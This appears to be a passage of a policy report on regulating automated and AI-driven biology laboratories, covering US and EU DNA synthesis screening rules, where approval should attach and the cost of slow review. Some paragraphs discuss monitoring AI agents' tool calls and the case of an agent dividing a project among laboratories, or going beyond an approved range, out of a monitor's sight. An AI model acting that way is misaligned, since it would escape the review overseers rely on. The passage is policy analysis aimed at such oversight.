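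The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains how it works in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

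The rule on benchtop machines comes closest to regulating an automated laboratory. A DNA synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Duke University uses the same approach of refusing by default. An agent with full control of the laboratory's other equipment would still need the screener's authorisation to print a sequence.

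The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier in the US market and to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, also calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Nextgov lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories.

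In October 2024, the UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. A laboratory should check whether any of it has since become compulsory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

Screening rules differ between EU countries, and some countries have none. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed common rules as part of the European Biotech Act. The proposal would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesis equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. A new advisory group would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

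The proposal is not yet law. *Bridging the Gap*, from the law firm Arthur Cox around mid-2026, reports that full negotiations had not begun on the regulation containing the screening rules. Ministers had agreed a position only on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

These measures regulate the supply of DNA and of the machines that make it. According to these accounts, none of them requires separate approval for automated laboratories. A cloud laboratory may have to buy its DNA from a certified supplier, but the screening rules do not determine which experiments its robots may then run.

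### Where should approval attach?

Existing and proposed rules require approval for different things, and they differ most in how well they deal with unintended harm.

| Approval attaches to | Example | Against misuse | Against unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Extra authorisation for higher-risk tasks | Helps where the developer controls access | Helps if someone can see the whole task |
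| The material | DNA screening; registration for listed agents | Helps | Helps, whoever chose the material |
| The protocol | Review of gain-of-function research | Depends on an honest application | Helps if reviewers can foresee the result |
| The customer | Identity and affiliation checks | Helps | Hardly helps |
| The facility | Containment rules; inspection | Helps through physical security | Helps to contain an accident |

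The Frontier Model Forum favours controls on the agent alongside other safeguards. For higher-risk work, it suggests access restrictions, additional authorisation, logging and human review. It recommends monitoring an agent's tool calls, code and data access together, because a worrying pattern may not be visible in any single exchange. A developer may be able to see a whole project that an agent has divided among laboratories, but cannot monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. The Forum also reports experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough.

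NTI's proposals focus on checking new DNA. This check works the same way for a malicious customer and for a well-meaning scientist whose agent has made a bad choice, and it gives a clear answer before anything is made. It cannot assess an experiment that needs no new DNA, so it must work alongside biosafety review.

The main question is what the experiment might produce, and reviewing the protocol comes closest to answering it. The July policy takes this approach. With an agent, however, the protocol may not exist when the reviewers meet. They would have to approve a range of organisms, changes and outcomes, as the Toronto chemist approved a list of wells, and require a new review for anything outside that range. Such a range is harder to define in biology because a small change to an organism can have unpredicted effects.

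Customer checks like those in *Know Your Scientist* address misuse almost exclusively. They are still worthwhile, since someone who has to give a real name and institution has more to lose. Facility rules are stronger against accidents, because containment limits the damage from a mistake by a student, a robot or an agent, and inspectors can confirm that it works. Remote access weakens the connection between customer checks and facility rules, because an inspected building may now run experiments for people the inspectors have never considered.

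Approval for dangerous biological work should depend mainly on the material and the protocol, because approving these covers both misuse and unintended harm. A licence for the agent would be a weak substitute. A biosafety committee would learn little about the experiment from it, and it would need renewing whenever the developer changed the model.

### The objection that review slows harmless work

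Many researchers accept some review but object to its breadth. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the July policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down gain-of-function research would impede the response to future outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness.

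Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports similar doubts from people who work on biosecurity. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University believes it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

In 2025, the government suspended 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies also stopped. The suspensions began before the new policy but remain in place while agencies set up the new reviews. Patients who might benefit from a delayed treatment are among those harmed, and nobody will be able to identify them.

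Part of the government's reply is in the policy itself, which does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures. The policy also excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and it provides for expedited reviews within 30 days in emergencies or for national security. Whether these provisions protect harmless work will depend on how cautiously institutions read the definitions. A university that could lose five years of funding has a strong incentive to send doubtful cases for review or to avoid them.

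Slow review would be a bigger problem with agents, because they can plan a new round of experiments within hours. If a project had six rounds and each needed a separate 90-day review, the reviews alone would take 540 days, while one review of the whole project would take 90. The time saved is a good reason to approve a well-defined range of experiments in advance, provided that the agent stops before going outside that range.

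The objection is weaker against DNA screening. Software can check a sequence quickly, and an honest buyer mainly has to prove who they are. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research network, supported a "commonsense" screening policy in its response to the executive order (EBRC 2025). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would help responsible companies, which now bear costs that less careful competitors avoid. NTI says major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market.

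Screening still takes people and money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the November policy but expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls it real progress but says NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding. If the officers fall behind, both harmless and suspicious orders will be delayed.

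Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with genetic material still cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A regulator could measure progress on both goals by publishing how many suppliers comply, how long legitimate customers wait and how many of their orders are delayed by screening.

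Defensive research needs particular care because a vaccine group may have good reasons to work with materials that trigger a review. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could give trusted users access for defensive work before opening a tool more widely. Biosafety committees could similarly give an experienced group standing approval for a defined kind of vaccine work. A named scientist would have to return to the committee before an agent goes beyond that work.
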